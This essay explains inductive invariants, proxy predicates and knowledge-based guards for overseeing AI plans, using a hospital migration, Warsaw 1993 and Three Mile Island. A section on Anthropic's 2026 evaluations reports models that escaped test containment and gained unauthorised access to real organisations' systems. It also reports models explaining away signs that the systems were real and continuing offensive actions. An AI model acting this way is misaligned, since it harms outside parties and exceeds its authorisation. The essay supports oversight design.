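# Stating safety invariants over partially observed real-world state for AI plans

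## Background: plans, states and inductive invariants

A safety invariant is a condition that must stay true for as long as a system runs. On a railway, for example, no two trains may be on the same stretch of track. Most software that handles money or that people's lives depend on has invariants too. Computer scientists have used invariants to prove programs correct since the 1960s, because an invariant lets them establish a fact about a whole run of a program by checking its steps one at a time.

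The method is appealing for AI planners, meaning AI systems that turn a goal into a sequence of actions, because a plan may be too long or too clever for anyone to judge as a whole. Nobody has to if some condition rules out disaster and every step of the plan keeps that condition true. Meijer, in *Guardians of the Agents* (2025), proposes a similar approach for AI agents that call software tools. The agent writes out its workflow first, and a checker tests the workflow against preconditions, postconditions and invariants before anything runs. The easier alternative is to ask the user for consent at every step, but Meijer expects users to tire of the questions and click "Allow" without reading them. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a broader programme, which asks for a proof that an AI system meets a safety specification relative to a mathematical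 model of the world.

All of this assumes that someone can write the condition down. That is routine when the condition concerns a program's variables, but much less so when the plan acts on an open world that its overseers only partly observe.

### A plan to move a hospital's records

Suppose a hospital wants to move its patient records to a new data centre, and an AI planner proposes a 40-step plan. The steps include copying records, redirecting the clinics' software to the new site, changing passwords and access rights, and deleting data from the old machines. The overseers (the people responsible for the system and entitled to stop or correct it) approve the steps one by one, but none of them understands the whole plan.

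Approval of this kind gives little protection by itself. Suppose step 29 deletes a backup. This is routine if two other good copies exist, but catastrophic if earlier steps have already removed them. An overseer who looks only at step 29 can't tell which is the case, and the arrangement was meant to spare people from rereading the 28 steps before it. The overseer needs a short statement, such as an inductive invariant, that describes the state just before step 29, has already been shown to hold, and settles whether the step may go ahead.

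### States, predicates and invariants

A *state* is everything true of the world at one moment that matters to the question asked, whether or not anyone can observe it. Lamport (2025), in *A Science of Concurrent Programs*, uses the example of a planet. Three numbers for its position and three for its momentum make up its state if the question is how it will move around its star, but we can't predict its weather from them. For the hospital, the state includes how many good copies of the records exist, who holds which passwords and how far the plan has got. It also includes facts that nobody has noticed. If a disk failed silently last night, there is one fewer good copy today, even if the dashboard doesn't show the loss.

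A plan takes the world through a sequence of states, and even a fixed list of 40 steps can produce many different sequences. For example, a copy may fail halfway, or a nurse may edit a record during the transfer. Lamport counts failures, timing and user input among the ordinary sources of this variation. A claim about a plan therefore has to cover every possible run, not just the one its designer had in mind.

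A *predicate* is a condition that is either true or false in a given state, such as "at least one good copy exists". An *invariant* is a predicate that is true in every state the plan can reach. An *inductive invariant* is a predicate that is true at the start and that every permitted step preserves. The *step check* tests whether a single step keeps the invariant true, assuming it was true before the step.

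To be of any use for safety, the predicate must also exclude the states that people fear. *Simplifying Safety Proofs with Forward-Backward Reasoning and Prophecy* (2026) gives the standard formal version. Let ι describe the possible initial states, τ the permitted steps and β the bad states. A predicate φ is a safe inductive invariant if it meets three conditions, where the arrow means "implies" and the prime marks the situation after a step:

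- Initiation: ι ⇒ φ. The predicate is true at the start.
- Consecution: φ ∧ τ ⇒ φ′. If the predicate is true and the plan takes a permitted step, the predicate is still true.
- Safety: φ ⇒ ¬β. No state in which the predicate is true is a bad one.

This suffices by induction on the number of steps. The predicate holds in the initial state, and if it holds after some number of steps, it holds after one more. So it holds in every state the plan can reach, and none of those states is bad.

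If each of the 40 steps can either succeed or fail, and the plan continues either way, there are 2⁴⁰ possible runs, or about 1.1 trillion. The step check has only 80 cases, two for each step.

### Where the method comes from

Apt and Olderog (2019), in *Fifty Years of Hoare's Logic*, trace the idea to a 1949 talk by Alan Turing, who suggested that the programmer make a number of assertions "which can be checked individually" and from which the correctness of the whole program follows. Floyd (1967), in *Assigning Meanings to Programs*, turned this into a formal method, though he credited the underlying ideas to Perlis and Gorn. He attached a proposition to each arrow of a program's flowchart and required a proof, for each command, that if the proposition on the arrow in is true, the proposition on the arrow out will be true as well. It follows by induction on the number of commands executed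 that if the proposition at the program's entry is true, every proposition reached afterwards is true when it is reached.

*An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (Hoare, 1969) applied the method to program text instead of flowcharts. Its notation P {Q} R means that if P is true before program Q starts, R will be true when Q finishes. Its rule for loops is a simple form of the step check. If one pass through the loop preserves a property, any number of passes will too.

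Later work by Ashcroft, by Owicki and Gries, and by Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, addressed programs with several processes running at once. Lamport (2024), in *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, observes that Floyd's separate propositions together form one inductive invariant if the state includes a variable for the point the program has reached. Adding such a variable is also useful for plans.

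### Counting copies

Let n be the number of intact copies of the hospital's records. At the start there is one, so n = 1. The hospital requires n ≥ 1 at all times, and the bad state is n = 0. Two kinds of step change the number:

- Copy: n′ = n + 1.
- Delete: permitted only if n ≥ 2, and then n′ = n − 1.

The candidate for φ is n ≥ 1. Initiation holds because 1 ≥ 1. Consecution must be checked for each kind of step. If n ≥ 1 before a copy, then n ≥ 2 after it, so n ≥ 1 still holds. A deletion happens only when n ≥ 2, so at least one copy remains. Safety holds because n ≥ 1 excludes n = 0. An overseer who has checked these two kinds of step can approve any plan built from them, in any order and of any length, without knowing what the plan is for.

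The other steps, such as changing a password, also pass the check, but only if someone has stated that they leave n unchanged. Most programmers assume that a variable they don't mention keeps its old value. Lamport warns that mathematics has no such convention, so if a formula does not specify a variable's new value, that value can be anything.

In Meijer's example of this problem, a user asks an agent to delete two text files, foo.txt and bar.txt, and the agent produces a plan that deletes every text file, because that plan is shorter. The plan satisfies the obvious postcondition, that the two named files are gone. It fails the check only after someone adds a frame condition, which requires all other files to stay unchanged. A checker for the hospital's plan would need frame conditions for every step that is not supposed to involve the records.

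If we remove the guard on deletion, the plan may delete a copy at any time. Initiation still holds, and n ≥ 1 still excludes n = 0. But consecution fails, because it must hold for every step, and deleting a copy at n = 1, where the predicate is true, leads to n = 0, where it is false.

### True but not inductive

A safe plan can fail the step check. Suppose an unguarded two-step plan copies the records and then deletes the old copy. If copying works, n goes from 1 to 2 and back to 1, so n ≥ 1 is an invariant of this plan. It is not inductive, because the step check for the deletion covers every state in which n ≥ 1, including the state in which the deletion is next and n = 1. Deleting the old copy in that state would leave no copies. The plan never reaches that state, but a checker cannot work that out from n ≥ 1 alone.

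We can fix this by strengthening the predicate to "n ≥ 1, and if the deletion is the next step, n ≥ 2". This is true at the start, when the copy is the next step and n = 1. The copy raises any n ≥ 1 to at least 2, so the new clause holds before the deletion, which then leaves n at least 1. The stronger predicate is therefore inductive, and it implies the weaker one that the hospital cares about. In Floyd's terms, the arrow between the two steps is now labelled "n ≥ 2".

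Verification researchers call this problem state a counterexample to induction. *CIll* (2026) explains that if the original predicate really is an invariant, no run can reach any such state, so a prover may add a clause that excludes it. *Large Lemma Miners* (2025) describes the same repair for hardware designs, where engineers add auxiliary lemmas until the conjunction becomes inductive. Both papers use language models to propose the missing clauses. This is sensible because the clauses must still pass the three conditions, so a wrong suggestion only wastes time.

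Lamport notes that every invariant is implied by some inductive invariant, so a suitable strengthening always exists in principle. One example is the predicate "the plan can reach this state", which is true at the start, is preserved by every step, and implies every invariant the plan has. But it is useless to the overseers, who would have to understand the whole plan to evaluate it. They want an inductive invariant that is short enough to read, and there is no guarantee that one exists. Lamport describes writing inductive invariants as a skill that comes only with practice. Tools for finding them exist, but he says he does not know how well they would work on industrial examples.

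When a step check fails, the plan may be unsafe, or the predicate may be too weak to show that it is safe. The overseers can look for a stronger predicate or insist on a guard. The choice matters if copying sometimes fails and leaves n unchanged. The guarded plan stays safe in that case because it does not delete when n = 1. In the unguarded plan, a failed copy leads to the supposedly "unreachable" state where only one copy exists and deletion is next, so the next step destroys the records. The strengthened predicate rules out this state only by assuming that copying works. The guard does not need that assumption, but it requires someone to find out, at the moment of deletion, whether n ≥ 2.

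### From counters to the world

Finding that out is harder than the arithmetic makes it look. Hoare said that his techniques apply *if* the user's intentions can be described rigorously as assertions about the values of variables. In the example, n is a variable by stipulation, but no instrument in the hospital directly measures whether a copy is intact. A copy may be complete but unreadable because someone has lost the encryption key, or readable but a week out of date. The migration software can count the copy commands that reported success, but that count may be higher or lower than n.

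The conditions that matter most for powerful AI planners are even harder to formalise. Two conditions cover much of what overseers would want to hold at every step of the hospital's plan, or of a far more dangerous one: "overseers can still halt the system" and "no irreversible harm so far". If both held throughout, the overseers could stop the plan at any point with no permanent harm done. Dalrymple and colleagues, who are optimistic about formal guarantees, concede that neither harm nor causation is easy to formalise in general.

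Both sentences also need rewording, because a predicate is true or false of a single state and neither sentence yet describes only the present state. "Overseers can still halt the system" concerns what could happen. If nobody presses the stop button all day, the day looks the same whether the button works or step 17 disconnected it. Lamport makes the general point that a possibility is not a property of any single run, because a run in which something does not happen leaves open whether it could have. "No irreversible harm so far" concerns what has already happened. The servers may look exactly the same after step 30 whether or not the records were unreadable for an hour during step 22, when a doctor in the emergency room needed them. Quint's *inductive invariants*, a tutorial for a language in which engineers specify protocols, explains that a correct state has to be described as a snapshot,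 with no reference to past events. The snapshot can include a past event only if the state contains a record of it, which Lamport calls a history variable.

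## World and sensor: the property wanted and the reading that stands for it

The migration software counts copy commands that reported success, while the hospital cares about copies it could restore. Software engineers have long had to reason about such differences, and Jackson and Zave (1995) clearly explained how in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*.

*The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) separates the *machine*, a computer and the software to be written for it, from the *environment*, the part of the world where the machine's effects matter. The two interact only through the events and states they share. In the paper's example of a lift, the machine shares the motor switch and the floor sensors with the environment, but not the position of the car or the departure of a passenger who got tired of waiting.

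A *requirement* is a condition on the environment that the customer wants the machine to bring about. It need not mention the machine. Zave writes that, for requirements, the environment is "the only thing". A *specification* is a condition the machine can meet by itself. It mentions only shared events and states, constrains only events the machine controls, and depends only on what has already happened. A programmer can therefore implement it without knowing anything about lifts or hospitals.

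A requirement and a specification are usually about different things, so something has to connect them. That is the job of a *domain assumption*, a statement about how the world behaves whatever the machine does. (The term comes from the pair's later work, which the University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a course glossary, summarises.) If E stands for the domain assumptions, S for the specification and R for the requirement, the engineer has to show that

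E, S ⊢ R

where ⊢ means that R follows by logic from what stands to its left. Jackson stresses that the derivation may not lean on any further knowledge of the world. Whatever it needs to know about the world has to appear in E.

### Entries, pushes and coins

Jackson and Zave's worked example is the turnstile at the entrance to a zoo. A visitor puts in a coin and pushes the barrier halfway, and the barrier then turns by itself and moves the visitor into the zoo. The required invariant is that entries never exceed payments. The machine detects coins and pushes and can lock or unlock the barrier, but it has no sensor for entries.

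The solution is to keep a stronger condition true:

entries ≤ pushes ≤ coins

The left half is a domain assumption that nobody can enter without pushing first, and that the next visitor can't push until the previous one has entered. The right half is the machine's responsibility and depends on another assumption, that nobody can push a locked barrier. The turnstile's hydraulic damping leaves at least 750 milliseconds between a push and the entry that follows, and at least 10 more before the next push. So once the visitors have used up their coins, the machine has up to 760 milliseconds to lock the barrier.

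Now suppose the damper leaks and visitors get through in half a second. The software can still lock the barrier after 700 milliseconds, as specified, but people will get in without paying. A programmer who studied the code would find nothing wrong with it.

### Designations and proxy predicates

Nobody can judge whether such an assumption is true without knowing what its words refer to. A *designation* is an informal rule linking a formal symbol to the fact in the world it stands for. Jackson's example is Mother(x, y). If the rule is "x is the mother of y", readers won't know whether stepmothers and adoptive mothers count. "x is the genetic mother of y" is better, though he can imagine a future in which even that is unclear. Every such rule has hard cases, so Jackson concludes that a claim that a system meets its requirements can't be more accurate than the designations it relies on.

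For the hospital, "intact" might mean "a technician could restore this copy today, with the keys the hospital now holds, and find every entry made up to an hour ago". This is a good designation, but no dashboard shows which copies meet it. The backup software can list the copies it marks as good. Let c be the length of that list and n be the number of intact copies, as before.

Jackson describes a similar pair of numbers for a warehouse. Engineers can define the expected stock as all recorded deliveries minus all recorded withdrawals, but the actual stock, which is what someone would find on the shelves, needs its own designation. Saying that the two are equal makes a claim about the world, namely that there is no theft.

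The overseers can read c but not n, so they replace n with c throughout, and the plan may delete a copy only if c ≥ 2. As before, c ≥ 1 is inductive. To derive the requirement n ≥ 1 from this, they need the domain assumption c ≤ n, meaning that at least as many copies are intact as the list shows. Then 1 ≤ c ≤ n, so the records are safe.

Suppose c and n are both 2 and a disk fails silently, so n drops to 1 while c stays at 2. The guard still permits a deletion. If the plan deletes the good copy, n = 0 and c = 1, and the records are gone even though the proof about c is still correct.

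The assumption c ≤ n is a second invariant, and the disk failure is a step that breaks it. But the failure is not part of the plan, so an overseer who reviews all 40 of the plan's steps will not see it.

Here "c ≥ 2" is a *proxy predicate*, a checkable predicate that people use in place of one they can't check directly. A proxy can be true when the wanted property is false, as with the failed disk, or false when the wanted property is true. Only the first error matters for showing that a guarded step is safe. The second blocks a step that could have gone ahead, which can also be dangerous, as at Warsaw in 1993, where an error of this kind contributed to two deaths.

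### Warsaw, 1993

On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 with 70 people on board landed at Warsaw in heavy rain and a shifting wind. An A320 slows down with reverse thrust, wheel brakes and ground spoilers, which are wing panels that destroy lift and press the wheels onto the runway. Reverse thrust and ground spoilers are dangerous in the air, so the designers built the aircraft to keep both locked until it had landed.

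The wanted property was "the aircraft has landed". The proxy for reverse thrust was compression of the shock absorbers in both main landing-gear legs, which required a load of at least 6,300 kg on each leg. The proxy for the spoilers was either this compression or a wheel speed above 72 knots on both sides. The domain assumption was that an aircraft that comes down on a runway soon puts its weight on both legs.

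On this landing, the crew had added about 20 knots to their approach speed because of reports of windshear, and they banked right to counter the crosswind. The right landing gear touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway. The wings were still carrying much of the weight, and the left gear did not register contact until nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. The spoilers and reversers began to work only then, and the wheel brakes, which depended on wheel speed, took about four seconds more. The crew could not override the lock. The aircraft left the end of the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment 90 metres beyond it. One pilot and one passenger died.

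The investigators mainly blamed the crew's decisions, since the crew could have abandoned the landing, and treated the braking logic as a contributing factor. The condition "no reverse thrust in the air" held throughout. The trouble came from a different requirement, that the aircraft be able to stop, which depended on the same proxy becoming true promptly. A predicate that errs on the safe side for one purpose may therefore err on the dangerous side for another. If the hospital's checker wrongly blocks step 29, an old backup survives a little longer, but patients may suffer if it wrongly blocks the step that reconnects the emergency room to its records.

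The designation was also unclear about whether an aircraft has landed when one main wheel is on the runway and the other is barely touching it. The nine-second figure is also a proxy, because the touchdown times depend on the same shock-absorber switches. The left wheels may have been lightly touching the runway for some of that time.

Ladkin, of Bielefeld University, later rewrote the crew manual's description of the A320's brakes in a diagram notation of Lamport's, and reported that this helped to identify ambiguities and gaps. But nobody could have learned from the diagram how a banked landing in a gusting wind loads the left landing gear leg.

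### Three Mile Island, 1979

Early on 28 March 1979, a fault shut down a reactor at the Three Mile Island power plant in Pennsylvania. Pressure in the cooling system rose and a relief valve opened, as it should have. When the pressure fell, the valve stuck open.

The operators wanted to know whether the valve was closed, and their proxy was a light on the control panel. In October 1979, the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island reported that the light showed only that the signal to close had been sent. Reading the light as "closed" depended on the domain assumption that the valve closes whenever it receives the signal. The operators relied on the light and did not heed other indications, and coolant escaped for more than two hours. The light looked the same whether the valve had closed or stuck open, so on that reading alone both states belonged to one observation class,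 the set of states compatible with what the operators had observed.

A second proxy, the water level in the pressurizer (a tank that controls the pressure in the system), made things worse. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, no instrument showed whether water covered the reactor core. The vessel around the core was always full in normal operation, so nobody had seen a need for one. The staff assumed that if the pressurizer level was high enough, water covered the core too, but this was false with the valve stuck open. Worried about overfilling the pressurizer, they cut the emergency cooling water from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100, and part of the core melted. The President's Commission concluded that the core would have escaped damage, even with the valve stuck open, if they had left the water running.

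Both assumptions were true on nearly every ordinary day, which is presumably why people trusted them, but an accident is the kind of situation where such assumptions fail. The Commission also found that several instruments went off their scales that morning because nobody had designed them to track an accident.

The same kind of valve had already stuck open in 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where operators also interfered with the emergency water, apparently because they relied on the pressurizer level. The reactor was running at only 9 percent power, and little harm resulted. The manufacturer and the NRC both investigated, but neither told other plants what operators should do.

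Jackson blames a missing designation for the misleading light. The indicator was supposed to show "shut" if and only if the valve was shut, but it showed whether current was flowing in the electromagnet that worked the valve. He thinks an explicit designation of "valve shut" would have made the mistake less likely. That is plausible, but a designation only settles what "shut" means, and someone would still have had to ask whether the current was good evidence of the valve's position.

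After the accident, the NRC required control rooms to have either a reliable, direct indication of whether relief and safety valves were open or a reliable reading of the flow in the pipes behind them. If the indicator was not qualified as safety equipment, operators also needed a backup method. The NRC's *Task II.D* applied the requirement for position indication to both existing plants and applicants for new licences, and the NRC's *References and Guidance* lists "Direct Indication of Relief and Safety Valve Position" among the provisions of federal regulations. Some plants put switches on the valve stems. EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, evaluated microphone-like sensors on the valve or its piping, since steam flowing through an open valve is much louder than the background noise around a closed one.

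No improvement to the plant's software could have replaced these sensors. Jackson makes the same point with his lift example, in which a customer wants the lift to cancel a passenger's request if that passenger gets out early. The requirement is easy to write down, but no program can satisfy it because ordinary lift equipment can't identify which passenger pressed which button. The customer has to buy different equipment or give up the requirement. Overseers of an AI plan may sometimes face the same choice.

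### Anthropic's evaluations, 2026

Anthropic regularly tests the hacking skills of its Claude models by having them search a simulated network for a hidden piece of text. The wanted property in these tests was that the model could not reach real systems. The proxy was a statement in the prompt that there was no internet access. The domain assumption was that somebody had actually cut the connection.

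In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of a test environment, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three incidents, spread over six runs, in which a model had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. Anthropic attributed the incidents to a misunderstanding with Irregular, the partner whose test environments it was using, and to a misconfiguration that had left the machines online without either company noticing.

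This proxy was worse than the one at Three Mile Island, where the panel light at least changed when the current did. The sentence in the prompt would have been the same whatever state the network was in, so it was no evidence about the connection. Anthropic listed the checks that could have helped: testing every route to the internet before the evaluations began, watching the logs in real time, and reviewing transcripts and network logs more thoroughly.

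In July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment, the harness being the software and set-up around the test. It reasoned that the models had been misled and believed, arguably reasonably, that the real systems were part of the simulation. In September, Anthropic withdrew that claim about the models' beliefs and reported two kinds of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which models explained away evidence that they were on the real internet, and recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing the task even when this could do harm. It found no attempt at concealment and no goals beyond the assigned task.

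It was most worried about Claude Mythos 5. When researchers edited the record of that model's run to make it clearer that the surroundings were real, the model still took offensive actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An internal research model had stopped on its own after concluding that its target was real, but when researchers reran it from points in the record of that run, it usually continued.

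The change came partly because the July judgement had itself relied on a proxy. To judge what the models believed, Anthropic read what they wrote in their reasoning. It later said that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". The incident count had a similar weakness. The first review covered runs that an automated search had flagged as possibly connected to the internet, and the search had missed some. The missed runs included a fourth incident, from January 2026, which brought the total to seven runs. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no further case of similar severity.

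The models' conduct matters a great deal for deciding whether to trust them, but less for judging the containment, which is supposed to hold whatever the model does. Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended.

### Assumptions with checks and owners

A proof over proxies establishes that the requirement holds if the domain assumptions hold. The step check can't establish those assumptions, so an overseer who receives a proof about a plan should also ask for a list of them. The overseer should expect each assumption to come with a check, or at least a named person responsible for it.

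The need to name who is responsible is easy to underestimate. Two organisations learned from the Davis-Besse incident that an assumption was wrong, but the operators who depended on it never heard. Anthropic and Irregular could each have tested the connection. Anthropic has since said that it is approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible, and it has set requirements that partners must meet before they run unreleased models without cybersecurity safeguards.

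For step 29 of the hospital's plan, which deletes a backup, the list might look like this:

| Domain assumption | Check | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| A technician can restore every listed copy | Restore each copy on a spare machine and compare its records with the live ones | Storage team |
| No copy has failed since its test | Block the deletion if the test is more than an hour old | Author of the plan checker |
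| The copies don't depend on the same disk or the same key | Compare disk serial numbers and key records | Security team |
| Nobody outside the plan deletes copies | No direct check; suspend all other deletion jobs during the migration | Operations manager |

The restore test is much better evidence than the software's list, because it would reveal a lost key or an unreadable disk. It takes hours of work, so the hospital will not want to run it before each of the 40 steps, but it does need to run it before the steps whose guards depend on n. The list can also go out of date while the plan runs, because the plan itself may make an assumption false, for instance by moving the log the software uses to count copies.

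### Where the checking stops

An obvious objection is that demanding a check for every assumption leads to a regress the overseers can never finish, because each check is another reading that needs its own assumption. Restoring a copy on a spare machine shows that the spare machine can read it, but the new data centre may have different hardware. A switch on a valve stem shows where the stem is, which is good evidence about the valve unless the stem has broken.

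This is right as a point of logic, and Jackson more or less concedes it when he says that recognition rules are inevitably imperfect. He answers that a rule only has to be good enough for the world as it will be while the system is in use. "b is a bird" is good enough for the software of a children's zoo, but not for a study of evolution. Engineers stop checking when the remaining error is small enough for the purpose, and they have some sound ways to find out whether it is.

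Regulators can measure how often a reading is wrong. In 1985 the NRC considered whether to interpret its rules as requiring an indicator at the valve itself. Its staff searched past event reports for valves that had shown as open when they were closed, or the reverse, and concluded that such errors were too rare to justify the change. Industry has sometimes wanted looser requirements. The BWR Owners' Group's *Regulatory Relaxation for the Post Accident SRV Position Indication System* (2004) reassessed the benefits of separate valve indicators in boiling-water reactors and argued for relaxing the requirement. Such disputes are about costs and error rates, so evidence can settle them.

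Engineers can also add a second reading. If two sensors are each wrong one time in a thousand, and their errors are independent, both will be wrong one time in a million. But independence is another domain assumption, and often a poor one. Either of two conditions could release the A320's spoilers, but neither was met in time, because compressed shock absorbers and fast-spinning wheels both require the wheels to press firmly on the runway. Similarly, two counts of the hospital's copies are no better than one if both come from the same log.

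Finally, they can state the conditions under which an assumption is supported and keep the system within those conditions. Jackson and Zave do this with the turnstile's lock. They know how it behaves when lock and unlock signals alternate, but they don't know what a second unlock signal in a row would do. The mechanism might ignore it, jam or break. They require the machine to alternate the signals, so the unknown case never arises and they don't need to investigate it.

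I think this is the most useful remedy for AI plans, because error rates from ordinary operation are little help in judging a plan that takes a system into unusual conditions.

A stated limit still needs someone or something to enforce it. The A320 at Warsaw touched down with a tailwind of about 18 knots, above its limit of 10. The cockpit instruments displayed the wind, but the crew did not act on it. The hospital can avoid relying on anyone's attention by writing the limit into the guard, so that step 29 cannot run if the restore test has expired or nobody has tried the hardware.

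## Knowledge: what overseers can establish under partial observation

The overseers can keep n ≥ 2 as a condition about the world, rather than replace it with a proxy such as c ≥ 2, and check whether their readings establish it. The guard on step 29 then becomes "the overseers know that n ≥ 2". Computer scientists have an exact definition of "know" for this purpose, which does not depend on how sure anyone feels.

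### Observation classes and the three verdicts

A *knowledge predicate* has the form "the overseers know that p". It is true when p holds in every state of the observation class, meaning every state compatible with what the overseers have observed.

Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, builds this up from whole runs. Two runs look alike to an observer if they have produced the same readings so far. The observer knows that p if p is true, at this point, in every possible run that looks like the actual one. A monitor, meaning a program that watches the readings as they arrive, can therefore return three verdicts on p:

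- *Known true*: p holds in every run that fits the readings.
- *Known false*: p fails in every run that fits the readings.
- *Unknown*: p holds in some of them and fails in others.

Suppose that the hospital's technicians restore both copies of the records at noon and that at most one copy can fail silently in any hour. At two o'clock they test again and find one copy unreadable.

| Time | Possible values of n | n ≥ 1 | n ≥ 2 |
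|---|---|---|---|
| Noon, after the test | 2 | known true | known true |
| One o'clock | 1, 2 | known true | unknown |
| Two o'clock, before the test | 0, 1, 2 | unknown | unknown |
| Two o'clock, after the test | 1 | known true | known false |

A guard that requires knowledge of n ≥ 2 would start blocking the deletion shortly after noon, even though nobody has seen a failure. The one-hour expiry on the restore test is laxer because it treats a copy as intact for an hour after its test, on the grounds that a failure within that hour is unlikely.

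Knowledge predicates work well as guards for two reasons. First, knowledge implies truth. If the overseers know that n ≥ 2, then n ≥ 2, so the earlier proof that a deletion leaves at least one copy still holds. Second, the overseers can always work out whether they know something, because the observation class depends only on their readings and on the model of how the system behaves. They can therefore evaluate "we know that n ≥ 2" even when they cannot evaluate "n ≥ 2".

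However, knowledge implies truth only if the actual run is one of the runs in the model. If a model contains only runs in which valves close when signalled, then by this definition the operators at Three Mile Island knew that their valve was shut, even though it was stuck open. The domain assumptions are therefore still needed, because they determine which states belong to the observation class.

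Bollig also assumes that the observer remembers every reading and can count the steps. A night shift that hasn't read the day shift's log has a larger observation class than the day shift had, so it knows less.

Knowing that something is true of a group can also fall short of what a step needs. If an alarm shows that one of two disks has failed, but not which one, the overseers know that n = 1 and still don't know which copy to keep. (Someone who has to halt a system is in the same position if one of two switches works and nobody knows which.)

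### Faults that come to light and faults that don't

An "unknown" verdict is tolerable if it will soon give way to a definite one, and the overseers can find out whether it will before the plan starts. A system is *diagnosable* if, whenever a fault occurs, the observer eventually knows that it has occurred. Bollig writes this as

G(e → F K P e)

which reads: at every moment (G), if a fault e occurs, then now or later (F) the observer knows (K) that a fault occurred at some time up to then (P).

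His examples are tiny systems whose observer sees one of two signals and never the fault itself. We can picture the signals as a green and a red light and the fault as a failing disk. Without a fault, the light stays green for ever. With one, it depends on the system:

- In S₁, the light stays green for one more step and then turns red for good. The observer knows about the fault two steps after it happens, because red appears only after faults.
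- In S₂, the light stays green for ever. The observer never finds out.
- In S₄, the light eventually turns red for good, but it may stay green for any number of steps first. The observer will find out, and nobody can say when.

S₄ is diagnosable by the definition above, but only because the model excludes the run in which the disk fails and the light stays green for ever. Overseers should be wary of such a guarantee, because it assumes that the light will eventually turn red, and they could never disprove that by watching it. Bollig notes that in finite-state models without exclusions of this kind, if a fault is always detected eventually, it is detected within some fixed number of steps. S₄ has no such limit, so a 40-step plan could finish, with its backups deleted, before the light changed.

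The overseers should therefore ask for a number D such that they will know about any fault within D steps. A proposed D fails exactly when the model contains two runs with the same readings, one with a fault D steps ago and the other with no fault. For a finite model, a program can search for such a pair in polynomial time. The computation needed to check arbitrary statements about knowledge and time can grow far faster.

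The delay also applies to confirming that no fault has occurred. Bollig proves that a system reveals every fault within D steps if and only if, once D steps have passed, an observer of a fault-free run always knows that no fault had occurred by D steps earlier. In S₁, where D is 2, a green light at step 28 establishes that nothing had failed by step 26, but not whether anything failed at step 27 or 28.

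If only the plan's own steps can cause the fault, pausing solves the problem. After two idle steps, a green light shows that nothing the plan did before the pause caused a fault, so the irreversible step can go ahead. If disks can also fail by themselves, one may fail during the pause, and a longer pause doesn't help because the overseer can never rule out a failure in the last two steps.

### The most permissive sound guard

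An AI agent usually acts on messages such as "check passed", which may or may not justify the next action. In *Ceci n'est pas une pipe*, Alglave and Cousot (2026) ask what a guard on the agent's actions can achieve when it can rely only on such messages. They assume a list of possible worlds, each marked acceptable or unacceptable for the proposed action. A guard is *sound* if it never accepts the action in an unacceptable world.

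The most permissive sound guard accepts a reading only if the step is acceptable in every listed world that produces that reading. A guard must respond in the same way to all worlds that produce the same reading, so if the step is unacceptable in any of them, accepting the reading would make the guard unsound. This guard therefore accepts exactly when the overseers know, in the sense used above, that the step is acceptable.

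An ideal guard would accept every acceptable world and reject every unacceptable one. Such a guard exists if and only if no acceptable world produces the same observations as an unacceptable one.

An overseer who is unsure whether a world is possible can safely add it to the list, because adding a world may block more steps but never allows a step that was blocked before.

The theorem has one consequence that I would not carry over into practice. If no listed world produces a reading, the guard accepts it, because "every listed world that produces it is acceptable" is trivially true. In an open world, a reading that the model excludes is good evidence that the model is wrong, as when the instruments at Three Mile Island went off their scales. The overseers should therefore make the guard refuse any reading that no listed world produces. If the list is complete, such a reading never arrives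 and the rule makes no difference.

A refusal doesn't show that the step is unsafe, since the same reading may come from both acceptable and unacceptable worlds. Alglave and Cousot let a guard report a reason for refusing only if the reason is true in every world that fits the reading. The reason helps people decide how to respond. For example, if the other copy is corrupt, someone must repair it, but if it is untested, a test may be enough.

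### Choosing enough sensors

If acceptable and unacceptable worlds look alike, the overseers need more sensors. A set of sensors is sufficient if, for every pair of an acceptable and an unacceptable world, at least one sensor gives different readings in the two. A program can easily check whether a given set is sufficient by going through the pairs. Deciding whether any set of at most k sensors is sufficient is NP-complete, so no known method is guaranteed to answer in polynomial time. Alglave and Cousot show that this holds even when every sensor has only two possible readings and only one world is unacceptable.

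This is manageable for a hospital, since a laptop can try all 4,096 combinations of a dozen candidate checks. Listing the worlds is much harder, and the theorem assumes the list is already available, along with the rules of the domain and the policy on what is acceptable. Whoever deploys the agent must supply those rules and that policy.

### A check made stale by a later edit

In the running example, an agent helps a woman called Oma renew her passport. The agent checks her draft application and records that it is ready. Oma then changes a required field. The message that the check succeeded is still in the agent's context and still true of the old draft, but it is no longer a reason to submit the new one.

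If a service has recorded the edit, the remedy is to treat each check as evidence about a particular draft. An edit invalidates the earlier checks, and the guard does not mark the new draft as ready until the agent has new checks of the photograph and the form and a new confirmation from Oma.

If nothing has recorded the edit, the world with the old draft and the world with the new one produce the same readings. The guard must then accept in both or refuse in both, and further reasoning over the agent's log can't distinguish them. Alglave and Cousot calculate that, for this step, a single service that reports edits is the smallest sufficient set of sensors.

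Even an overseer with perfect memory can make this mistake. In Bollig's logic, an observer who knows that p will always know that p *was* true, but this isn't knowledge that p is true now. Similarly, the hospital's restore test shows only that the copy was intact when it was tested. So the predicate in the guard should include the time or version it refers to, as in "the overseers know that this copy was intact at noon", and the plan needs a separate reason to think that nothing has changed since.

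That reason can't come from the guard, which controls only the agent's actions. According to Alglave and Cousot, a predicate holds throughout a guarded run if it holds at the start and is preserved both by the agent's steps that the guard allows and by everything that users and the environment may do. Oma's edit and the hospital's silent disk failure are not the agent's steps, so the guard can't stop them, and the check has to cover them separately.

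### Monitors for physical systems

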